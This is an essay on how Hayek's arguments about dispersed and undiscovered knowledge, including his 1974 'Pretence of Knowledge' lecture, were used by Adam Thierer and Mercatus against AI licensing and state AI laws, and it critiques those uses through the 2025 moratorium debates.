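# Hayek's "Pretence of Knowledge" in the Case Against Comprehensive AI Regulation

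## What Hayek argued about the limits of knowledge, 1944 to 1974

Much of the political dispute over artificial intelligence is about when rules should apply. Ex ante rules apply before a product's release. AI licensing, for example, requires developers to get official approval before developing or releasing certain AI systems. Ex post rules, such as liability for damage, apply after a product has caused harm. Supporters of ex ante rules often invoke the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow governments to take protective measures before anyone has fully established a harm. Opponents answer that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with many uses across the economy, most of them unknown at the start, and that no regulator can foresee how people will use it or how it will go wrong.

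A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe AI models, put a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Adam Thierer and other writers who are or were at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, are among the best-known opponents of requiring approval in advance. Thierer calls the alternative permissionless innovation, and the case for it draws on Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), the Vienna-born economist who spent much of his career at the London School of Economics. Hayek argued with socialists, and later with economists who thought they could manage employment, but he wrote nothing about AI policy.

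### Facts that other people hold

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a society's economic problem arises because no single mind has all the relevant information. The facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge held by separate people. If one mind had all of this information, including everybody's preferences and all the available means, the best use of resources would follow by logic alone. Economists now use the term "knowledge problem" to mean that the facts needed to direct an economy are scattered among many people, and that some do not exist until people act.

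In Hayek's account, everybody plans, and the dispute is over who should do it. Under central planning, one authority directs the whole economy according to one plan, while under competition many people make their own plans and adjust them to one another. Which works better depends on which makes fuller use of what people know, and the answer varies with the kind of knowledge. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. He rested his case on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. No central office can gather such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things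 that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important to a particular decision.

Hayek therefore argued that the decision has to lie with the person on the spot. That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek used the example of tin to show how prices make up for this. Suppose that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or that a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin see the higher price and economize, without knowing which of these happened or where. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the users of those substitutes adjust in turn, and so do the makers of everything that contains tin. Only a handful of people ever know the original cause. Hayek did not think these adjustments were perfect, but his argument required only that tens of thousands of strangers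 "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order.

### Facts that nobody holds yet

In the tin example, somebody knows about the new use or the lost supply, and the difficulty is communicating the consequences to everyone else. A deeper kind of ignorance concerns facts that no one will know until people experiment, such as which of several designs customers will prefer or what a new material will be good for. A planner could not learn these facts even by interviewing the entire population.

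Hayek argued most directly in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that market competition is justified because it brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. He compared it to a sporting event or an examination, which would be absurd to hold if we knew the winner beforehand. Even which goods are scarce, and how valuable they are, must be discovered through competition. Much of the relevant knowledge is a knack for noticing opportunities, which people cannot write down and report to a government agency, and which they use only when prices direct their attention to something worth looking for.

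Hayek admitted that if we use competition only where we do not know the facts in advance, we can never check how many of the discoverable facts it has found. Evidence can show only that societies that rely on competition do better at this than societies that do not, and he thought the history of civilization settled that comparison. This is much looser support than a measured effect, and it is little help in judging any single rule or industry.

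Discussions of Hayek often conflate the two kinds of ignorance, which support different conclusions. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, separates the claim that free markets make the best use of dispersed knowledge from the claim that they are best at creating new knowledge through innovation. The second claim matters more for a new technology. A regulator can collect much of what other people already know by holding hearings, demanding documents from companies and hiring engineers, but these methods don't produce knowledge that nobody has yet.

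In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek had already based a general case for freedom on this deeper ignorance. He argued that if we granted freedom only where we knew beforehand that it would do good, we would lose the developments nobody could foresee, which are the main reason for wanting it. A society that permitted only the experiments that accepted opinion considered worthwhile might learn to predict the result of everything it did, but he thought it would stagnate because nothing would happen to teach it anything new. He objected to giving one agency the exclusive power to stop others from trying, on the presumption that it knows better, though he did not object to organization as such.

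That passage is closer to the later dispute over licensing than anything Hayek wrote about tin. In it, he admits that the chances freedom opens up involve "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority", and that a net gain is only highly probable. He presented it as a matter of faith that the good would outweigh the bad over many trials, and did not claim to have shown that this holds for every kind of trial, however bad its worst outcome.

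### The lecture of 1974

Hayek shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics with Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who favoured planning, and gave the prize lecture in Stockholm on 11 December. Caldwell (2016), in *Hayek's Nobel*, recounts that Hayek wrote the lecture in about two weeks during a trip to Japan and at first meant to call it "The Dangers of the Scientistic Error". Hayek used "scientistic" to describe copying the habits of the physical sciences where they do not fit. Caldwell observes that the lecture's central message concerns method, with economic ideas used mainly as examples. The lecture has kept a following at Mercatus. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, reissued it in 2024 as *Hayek's Nobel 50 Years On*, with introductions by Caldwell and by Boettke and Boudreaux, who both held posts at Mercatus at the time.

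Hayek (1974) began *The Pretence of Knowledge* with the inflation of the time, which he blamed on economists: "as a profession we have made a mess of things." For thirty years most of them had believed that total employment rises and falls with total demand for goods and services, so a government could secure lasting full employment by keeping total spending at the right level. This is the Keynesian theory, though Hayek did not use the name. He thought the theory was false and the policy harmful. He argued that new money draws workers into jobs that last only while the money keeps flowing, or perhaps only while it flows faster and faster.

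Hayek thought the theory owed its standing to the statistics that supported it. Governments publish figures for employment and spending, and the two are roughly correlated. Hayek himself blamed unemployment on distorted prices and wages, which create a mismatch between what people want to buy and where labour and other resources are at work. Nobody can measure that distortion, because nobody knows what the undistorted prices would be. Physicists can usually measure the factors that matter in their theories, but social scientists are tempted to treat factors as important because they can measure them. A false theory may therefore have better "scientific" evidence than a true one. One can accept this warning and still doubt Hayek's account of unemployment, which he admitted he could not test statistically.

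Hayek explained the difference with a distinction he borrowed from the mathematician Warren Weaver. A system of *unorganized complexity* has many elements, but it is enough to know how often their various properties occur. The usual example is a gas, whose behavior can be predicted from averages without tracking each molecule. In *organized complexity*, the result also depends on how the individual elements connect with each other, as it does in a market. Two economies with the same average wage and total output may respond quite differently to a shock, depending on who supplies whom. Forecasting particular events in such a system would require full information about each element, which averages cannot provide.

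Without that information, the observer can still make what Hayek called *pattern predictions*, which forecast the general form of an outcome but not its particular events. His example was a ball game between people of about equal skill. If we knew each player's state of attention and the condition of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. But we cannot find these things out, so the result is beyond scientific prediction. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will still soon recognize which one is being played, and what sorts of moves to expect and not to expect. Hayek counted such predictions as real empirical knowledge because they can turn out wrong.

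Hayek praised mathematical equations for describing a pattern even when nobody knows the numerical values. He thought the difficulty lay in ascertaining all the particular facts, which is sometimes impossible, rather than in computing power. Once someone had ascertained them, he said, modern computers could easily put them into the formulae and derive a prediction. He said he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

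Hayek turned to political power only near the end of the 1974 lecture. He argued that attempting the impossible may do little harm in the physical sciences, where an overconfident experiment can still teach something. In society, the mistaken belief that some power would do good is likely to give an authority "a new power to coerce other men". Even if that power is not bad in itself, its use is likely to impede processes, above all the market, that help people without their understanding how. He therefore asked reformers to work like gardeners, who provide the conditions in which plants grow, rather than like craftsmen, who shape an object to a design. Reformers who worked this way would still have much to do, but they would not dictate the result.

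The lecture criticizes demand management, the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* with its forecasts made in the name of science, and the wider hope of running society by conscious control. It does not discuss product safety or licensing. Its argument also relies throughout on a contrast with the physical sciences, which Hayek said had succeeded in fields where a few variables explain what happens. An AI model does not fit neatly on either side of that contrast, because it is an engineered product that laboratories can test and also something that millions of people will put to uses of their own. Anyone who cites the lecture against AI licensing also has to argue that the range of uses matters more than the ability to test the model in a laboratory.

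### The regulations Hayek accepted

Hayek did discuss the regulation of dangerous things in two other books. In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, his wartime attack on central planning, Hayek (1944) distinguished his argument from "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude". He ruled out controls on prices and quantities, because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances. But he considered some restrictions on methods of production "fully compatible with the preservation of competition", including forbidding certain poisonous substances or requiring special precautions in their use, limiting working hours, and requiring sanitary arrangements.

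Hayek held that such a restriction must apply equally to all potential producers, must not be a roundabout way of controlling prices and quantities, and must have advantages that exceed its social costs. *The Road to Serfdom* goes further and calls for public action where the price system fails. When an owner's activity harms others and nobody can effectively charge the owner for the damage, as with factory smoke or some effects of deforestation, "direct regulation by authority" has to replace the price system.

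The distinction between price controls and safety rules follows from the tin example. Makovi, in *The Freedom of the Prices*, connects Hayek's views on the rule of law in the 1944 book with his 1945 theory of prices. If a government fixes the price of tin, users no longer learn that they should economize, but if it bans tin in baby food, the market adjusts much as it would to any other change in demand. Hayek wrote in 1960 that a free system can adapt to almost any general prohibition, so long as the adjusting mechanism keeps working.

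In the sixth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek described general rules as useful to people not yet known, in circumstances "which cannot be foreseen in detail". He saw ignorance of particulars as a reason to govern by general rules known in advance, never as a reason to have no rules.

Hayek set out this position most fully in chapter 15 of *The Constitution of Liberty*. He argued that a free system allows general regulations that set conditions for everybody engaged in an activity. If a government bans the making of phosphorus matches for health reasons, or permits it only with certain precautions, the measure has to be judged by comparing its total costs with the gain, because general principle cannot settle the matter. Hayek thought such rules wise "only in exceptional cases", since people almost always underestimate the cost and can never fully count the new developments that a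 rule prevents. His argument from undiscovered facts therefore counts against safety regulation but does not decide the case by itself.

Hayek also accepted that officials may need some discretion, for example in slaughtering cattle to stop a contagious disease, closing an infected well, setting precautions for transmitting high-tension electricity, and applying safety rules for buildings. He required that a general rule limit this discretion and that an independent court be able to review its use.

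He was stricter about licences, because a licence decides who may enter a trade. He doubted the need for most of them, and suggested that even for doctors it might be enough to protect the title and punish those who falsely claim it. But he found it "probably undeniable" that it is desirable for some trades, such as the sale of poisons or firearms, to admit only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities. In those trades, he argued, everyone who has the qualifications must have a right to the licence, enforceable in court if necessary, and the authority may not refuse it on grounds such as "local need" that it assesses at its own discretion.

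These licences were for people, and Hayek did not consider a scheme that approves products one at a time, but his conditions can still be used to test one. A licensing law would satisfy his requirement of general rules if it published its safety criteria, required the agency to approve any system that met them and let developers appeal to a court. It would then have to be judged on its costs. A law that let officials refuse a model because they thought its release unwise would fail the requirement, whatever its costs.

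## How Thierer and Mercatus applied the argument to AI, 2014 to 2022

The argument from ignorance came to AI policy from internet policy. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send commercial email over ARPAnet, the government network that grew into the internet. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, suggested that the officials behind such restrictions meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. After the government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, people built web browsers, online shops and search engines without having to ask anyone's permission.

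Thierer wanted the same treatment for every new technology. Under permissionless innovation, people may try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Society deals with any other problems if they arise. The term came from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. Manne (2014) noted in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* that Cerf had been thinking of private gatekeepers rather than government.

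The Mercatus paper *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell 2017) brought the argument to AI after the White House asked for public comments on the subject in 2016. Legal scholars had by then proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems as safe, a Federal Robotics Commission and an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, so the dispute about approving AI in advance began before chatbots made it famous.

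### The argument in five steps

Thierer never laid the argument out as a proof. Assembled from his books, papers and essays, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can foresee how people will use a new technology or how it will go wrong. Thierer wrote in 2014 that we can't accurately predict how people will use new tools, or even which of them will succeed. Thierer and colleagues told AI policymakers to start from the recognition that "we possess limited knowledge about the future".
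2. Trial and error reveals the uses and the failures. Thierer made this point about AI in an essay for a technology-policy blog, Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), where he argued that some problems come to light only through experience.
3. A requirement to get approval first stops the trials, or makes them rarer. This is the main charge against the precautionary principle in both the 2014 book and its expanded edition, Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*.
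4. Rules written in advance therefore err in two directions. The 2022 Technology Liberation Front essay calls them over-inclusive, because they cover problems that never develop, and under-inclusive, because they miss harms that nobody anticipated.
5. The law should therefore leave people free to experiment by default and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions in advance. When harm occurs, lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law can deal with it.

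Steps two and three come largely from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who attacked what he called "trial without error" in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky reasoned that if people may not act until they know the outcome, they can never act, because they learn the outcome by acting. He added that caution also causes harm, since existing hazards continue to hurt people when nobody may try the device that would reduce them.

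Thierer and colleagues illustrated the second point with driverless cars. They cited projections from a Mercatus filing that 15,500 more people would die on the roads over 31 years if regulation slowed deployment by 5 percent, and 112,400 more over 40 years if it slowed deployment by 25 percent. It is plausible that delay would increase deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. But these are precise forecasts, decades ahead, of how a new technology will spread and perform, and according to step one of the argument, nobody can make such forecasts.

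Thierer's argument about personal data best illustrates step one. In 2013 Edith Ramirez, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, told companies not to keep personal information without an identified purpose. Thierer replied that translation tools, instant spell-checkers and fraud detection had come partly from uses people found for data after collecting it. The companies had not known of these uses beforehand either, so their ignorance was the deeper of Hayek's two kinds.

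For step three, Thierer told the story of Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company whose lawyers advised it to ask the Federal Communications Commission for a ruling first. The commission took 18 months to decide in its favour. Skype's founders, working abroad, did not ask for a ruling and gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story, which comes from the company's own former lawyer, shows that even a favourable ruling can ruin a company if it comes too slowly, though the public did not lose the experiment, because Skype carried it out.

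Thierer and colleagues supported the conclusion by comparing the United States, where the Clinton administration left the internet mostly to the private sector, with the European Union, which adopted strict data protection rules in 1995. In 2015, 11 of the 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU. But the other nine came from China, Japan and South Korea, and China's government was known for controlling the internet. They also reported a growing consensus that much of the gap between America and Europe is cultural. The comparison is compatible with the argument, but it can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of attitudes to failure or access to capital.

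The five steps also depend on an unstated premise, that most mistakes are small enough to survive and correct. Thierer took this premise from the writer Virginia Postrel, who described mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Without it, step five would not follow even if step two were entirely true.

### How much of this is Hayek

Both editions of *Permissionless Innovation* open with a quotation from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*. The 2016 edition also lists Hayek among the "rational optimists" about technology and cites the same book in its conclusion. In the passages its index lists under "knowledge problem", Thierer argues that regulators cannot know enough to plan for every outcome. In them he relies not on Hayek but on the legal scholars Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, and Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner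 who asked her colleagues for "regulatory humility". The economics website Econlib credits the term "knowledge problem" to a 1985 book by the economist Don Lavoie, not to Hayek.

The 2017 paper does not mention Hayek. It argues from the limits of forecasting and quotes Wildavsky. The main text of the 2022 essay does not mention him either, and draws on Wildavsky, Postrel and Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering who wrote about how designers learn from failure. None of the passages supporting the five steps contains the phrase "pretense of knowledge". The argument about AI is much closer to *The Constitution of Liberty* than to the 1974 lecture.

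Others in the same circles did make the connection openly. *Precautionary Principle*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes Hayek on what would happen if people acted only on the best available knowledge, and uses the passage to oppose the demand that innovators foresee the effects of their products.

In Hayek's account, the users of tin could respond to a change in its price without knowing the cause. Thierer's account has no counterpart to this. If an AI system causes harm, the remedies in step five depend on somebody noticing the harm, tracing it to the system, and bringing a claim or alerting an agency.

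### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

People can accept step one and reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that it is extremely difficult to control. Many scholars of technology take this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason to intervene while a technology is still young.

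Thierer answered in a 2018 essay archived by the Technology Liberation Front (2023). He treated the dilemma as roughly a restatement of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. He complained that people who call for early or "upstream" control seldom say what the rules would be. He thought the exceptions, such as proposals for a federal AI agency or a robotics commission, would regulate hypothetical harms.

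That is a fair complaint about many people who invoke Collingridge, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. If society discovers a harm only after it has come to depend on the technology, the lawsuits and recalls of step five arrive when the technology is hardest to change. The pacing problem also slows the courts, since they are part of the legal system.

To keep law from falling behind technology, Thierer suggested in the 2016 edition that every new technology rule should expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renewed it. The 2022 Technology Liberation Front essay cites a Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated, which is a reason to want something like these expiry dates. But a rule that expires and comes up for review is itself a trial that people can learn from. If lawmakers can write such rules, which is the idea behind adaptive regulation,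 ignorance of the future is a weaker reason for having no rules.

### Would a permit agency have allowed cash machines?

In 2019 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York and a candidate for president, proposed a federal agency that would issue permits to companies whose automation plans would displace workers. To get a permit, a company would have to offer those workers new jobs at equal pay, or severance. In a reply, also in the Technology Liberation Front archive, Thierer asked what such an agency would have done in the early 1980s, when many people feared that cash machines would make bank tellers obsolete. He suspected it would have refused to permit the machines, because regulators have an incentive to be cautious. He wrote that the country instead ended up with more bank workers, doing different jobs.

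The history of the cash machine's first decades supports his claim. The economist James Bessen has explained that the machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. An official studying a single branch in 1982 would have correctly predicted fewer tellers there but would not have foreseen the new branches.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 600,000 bank tellers in the late 2000s and fewer than 400,000 by 2022, as customers moved to online and mobile banking. The decline was already well under way in 2019, when Thierer cited cash machines and online banking as cases where the feared job losses "never even materialized". His claim was about bank staff as a whole and may be true of them, but it is not true of tellers.

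So the example supports step one fairly well, since an agency in 1982 would probably have foreseen neither the long reprieve nor the fall. It offers much less support for his further claim that such surprises are usually beneficial. The agency also might not have refused a permit, because De Blasio's scheme let a company earn one by looking after the workers it displaced, and a bank that was opening branches could have done that cheaply. Finally, the example is about lost jobs, and money can make up for much of that loss, so it has little bearing on whether to license AI systems that might be dangerous.

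### The exception for catastrophic harm

Thierer always allowed for exceptions. In 2016 he noted that governments restrict possession of uranium and bazookas, and he accepted at least a light version of precaution where a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Thierer and colleagues put the test for AI in a footnote, which says that more regulation may be warranted when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

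In the 2022 Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer gives nearly the same list, adds harms "directly threatening to life and limb", and joins the items with "or" instead of "and". With "and", a harm has to meet every condition, so a technology with a one percent chance of killing a million people would fail the test because the harm isn't probable enough, although the expected toll is ten thousand deaths. With "or", any irreversible harm would qualify, and so would anything that directly threatened a life, including many medical devices and vehicles. Thierer can hardly have meant that, since he reserves the exception for the most extreme controls and insists that the vast majority of AI technologies fall outside it. He thought that autonomous weapons met the test, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling might.

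A harder problem is that applying the words "highly probable" means estimating the likelihood of a harm before it happens, and the 2022 essay requires critics to prove their case with risk analysis. This is easy enough for weapons, because their effects are well known. But under step one of the argument, nobody has the knowledge to make that estimate for a new kind of system. The exception therefore works worst for unfamiliar dangers, where it is also least safe to assume that mistakes can be corrected.

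### The forecast of 2017

Thierer and colleagues themselves predicted that most AI put into use over the next few decades would "likely remain weak and highly specialized". By "weak" they meant built for one narrow task, like trading software that cannot find a route through traffic. Within about six years, millions of people were using single language models to write code, draft letters, translate and answer medical questions. The prediction was wrong about where AI was heading, though it could be literally true of most systems, since narrow ones such as spam filters are still everywhere.

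In one way, the error supports the argument. Three people who followed the field closely and had no wish to exaggerate its dangers could not predict its development six years ahead, and there is no reason to think a licensing agency set up in 2017 would have done better. The agency might have spent those years writing standards for trading software and voice assistants.

But the paper also relied on the same picture of AI as the forecast. It advised policymakers to distinguish among AI's many applications, exempt the harmless ones and study those that posed direct risks to health or safety. That advice is sensible when each application is a separate product. It is much harder to follow when the same model helps one person with homework and another with a medical decision, and when a flaw in the model can affect thousands of products at once. The forecast's error therefore strengthens step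 one but weakens the unlisted premise that errors stay small, and the conclusion needs both.

### Early objections

In December 2018 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a leading society of computer scientists, printed a debate on whether to regulate AI. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued for regulating applications of AI but not research. O'Sullivan and Thierer answered in *Counterpoint* that innovators should have room to develop the technology. The article's subtitle proposes permissionless innovation as "the governing policy for AI technologies".

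The two sides were closer than the format suggests, since neither wanted to regulate AI as such. They differed over whether to write new rules for particular uses before much harm had occurred. Etzioni proposed, among other things, requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human. The argument from ignorance has little force against such a rule, because nobody needs to foresee every use of chatbots to know that people want to be told when they are talking to one, and the rule stops hardly any experiments. O'Sullivan and Thierer had a better reply in their 2017 paper, where they argued that existing law may already cover many of the problems and that lawmakers should look there first.

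In a 2021 white paper, Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University accused advocates of permissionless innovation of turning precaution into a straw man and offering a false choice between innovation and regulation, according to the summary in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. Their counterexample was the EU's draft AI law. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but for many other systems it only required transparency or encouraged voluntary codes of conduct, both of which Thierer recommends.

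The charge that Thierer attacks a straw man has some merit. He usually defines the precautionary principle as a demand that innovators first prove their creations are harmless. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that a strict application would have banned "planes, trains, and automobiles". But the classic formulation is the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which he quotes in the 2022 essay. It calls only for "precautionary measures" when an activity threatens health or the environment and the science is not fully settled. A speed limit would count as such a measure. In Thierer's defence, the statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and a regulator could interpret that strictly.

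Thierer had already conceded part of this objection. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), he granted that the precautionary principle comes in many forms and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He complained that it does not tell anyone when to apply precautions or how to weigh their downsides. The 2022 essay likewise recognizes many hybrids between the two poles and addresses only which pole the starting point should be nearer to. This position survives the objection, but it is more modest. Step three counts heavily against a law that makes every developer wait for approval, and much less against one like the EU draft, which banned a handful of uses and allowed most trials to continue.

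## The argument in the fights over AI licensing and state laws, 2023 to 2026

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the idea of licensing AI had moved from law reviews to the US Senate. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a Judiciary Committee hearing where senators suggested licensing powerful AI systems and creating a federal agency to do it. The witnesses accepted at least part of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) widely, and perhaps to develop one. They noted that such licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking (passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*).

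Thierer had by then left Mercatus for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and answered with Neil Chilson in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They did not mention Hayek. They mainly argued that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that the government lacks. They granted that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But they argued that deciding whether to restrict AI in policing takes different knowledge from deciding whether to restrict it in music or games, and that existing agencies already employ people who know these fields. They also argued that an agency with power over every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy.

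This is an argument from dispersed knowledge, but the knowledge belongs to officials. Hayek's example was a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty, while Chilson and Thierer use the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff know about cars. If those staff can judge a driverless car, regulators are less ignorant than Thierer's earlier writing suggested, and the argument supports dividing the work among agencies more than it supports leaving AI alone. It also has less force against Anderljung's proposal, which covered only the most capable models, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes the kind of technical knowledge that Chilson and Thierer thought might be worth collecting in one place.

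Their second argument is about regulatory capture. Companies that help write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs, and Chilson and Thierer remarked on how chummy Altman had been with the senators. This argument does not depend on regulators' ignorance, since a regulator who knew everything about AI could still be captured.

They came closest to Hayek's 1974 lecture when they discussed mandatory audits. They argued that developers update AI systems weekly or daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. They added that there is no scientifically correct way to rank privacy, safety and accuracy against each other. That is true, but the ranking is a question of values, and legislatures routinely settle such questions without claiming scientific knowledge.

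### What Thierer would have instead

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the 1950s, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. Thierer (2024) attacked the order in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024 and proposed an alternative. Agencies would use their existing powers, such as product recalls and consumer protection and civil rights laws, to deal with AI in their own sectors. Developers would work out voluntary standards with other interested parties, as they had with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Regulators would judge what AI systems do rather than how companies build them. Congress would override state and local laws that interfered with a national market.

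In his testimony, Thierer argued for this programme mostly from history and geopolitics. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s with America's lead in digital technology, noting that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American. He said that if a Chinese company had launched the first major generative AI model, it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. Rivalry with China may be a good reason to avoid slowing American companies down, but it does not show that governments know too little. It could equally justify subsidies or a state-directed research programme, and Hayek's argument counts against both.

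Thierer said in his testimony that Congress should ideally extend Section 230 to new AI systems. This provision of a 1996 American law protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The proposal is hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation, because the case for letting people experiment first relies on courts to provide a remedy afterwards. Thierer reasonably worried about a flood of frivolous lawsuits, but every claim the protection blocks leaves one less way to correct a mistake.

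### A pause on new rules

Two months later Thierer turned the argument from ignorance into a legislative proposal. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, published in May 2024, he asked Congress to block four things for a time:

- any new regulatory agency for AI in general
- new licensing schemes
- open-ended liability for algorithms
- state and local rules that interfere with a national market in AI services

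Existing law would remain in force, and states would keep some of their traditional authority over areas such as education, insurance and policing. Federal agencies would review how their current rules applied to AI.

Thierer gave two reasons for the pause. It would give new products room to grow, especially those from small companies and open-source developers. It would also give policymakers time to find out which problems needed attention, and help everyone "gain knowledge by testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". The second reason applies the argument from ignorance to policy, and it is attractively modest because it allows for the possibility that some new rules may be necessary.

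However, a moratorium allows experiments with products while stopping most experiments with rules, because legislatures cannot test policies they are barred from enacting. If Colorado requires developers to guard against discrimination by algorithms and Utah does not, other states can compare the results, much as Hayek thought customers learn by comparing competing firms. Thierer could reply that a bad state law does damage beyond the state's borders, because AI companies sell nationally. That is a good reason to limit some state laws, but it is an argument about interstate commerce rather than about the limits of regulators' knowledge.

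His precedents also suggest that such pauses tend to last. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law limited the regulation of commercial human spaceflight, and Thierer (2025) gives its expiry date as 2028 in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*. These laws may have been wise, but neither is an example of legislators using a short pause to learn what rules to write. The 2024 proposal set no length for the AI moratorium and no test for when policymakers had learned enough.

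### Congress and the state laws

By the end of March 2025, legislators across the United States had introduced more than 900 AI bills that year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. In comments to a House working group in April, Thierer presented the moratorium as a second-best option. He would have preferred Congress to override the state laws outright, but thought it might not agree on what should replace them. He repeated the two reasons from 2024 word for word. The rest of the filing is mostly about the cost of complying with conflicting state laws and the danger of falling behind China.

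He added that "at a minimum" the moratorium should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California tried to do in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Frontier models are the ones most likely to fall under Thierer's own exception for catastrophic harm. He objected that California would be regulating companies outside its borders, but that objection supports federal rules on frontier models as much as it supports having no rules.

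Republicans in the House put a moratorium into their budget bill that spring. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits Thierer with first suggesting a learning period, but argues for a much narrower version than the Republicans proposed.

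Thierer's 2024 proposal would have restrained both the federal government and the states, but the House bill restrained only the states. The argument from ignorance implies restraining both, since officials in Washington can't foresee the future any better than officials in Sacramento. Restraining only the states needs another justification, such as avoiding fifty sets of conflicting rules or keeping up with China.

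When Thierer testified for the moratorium in May, little remained of the argument from ignorance except the name "learning period". He warned that American companies would be squeezed between European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state rules, asked the subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of legal definitions, and spoke of an "AI Cold War" with China. He may have judged that legislators would find these arguments more persuasive. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who had signed his state's AI law despite worrying about a patchwork of such laws, endorsed a federal moratorium that month.

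The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine state laws protecting children and privacy online. She negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain laws, but the deal collapsed before the vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

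The argument from ignorance was of little use against these objections, because robocalls and fake sexual images had already hurt people and legislators did not have to predict the harm. Thierer argued that existing law covered many such harms and that states could still pass rules that did not single out AI. He also cited the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing sexual images without consent, as an example of what Congress could do, although that law is a new rule aimed partly at AI.

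The White House tried again in the autumn. In December, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, the second such defeat of the year. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December aimed at overriding state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

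### Mercatus and the return of Hayek

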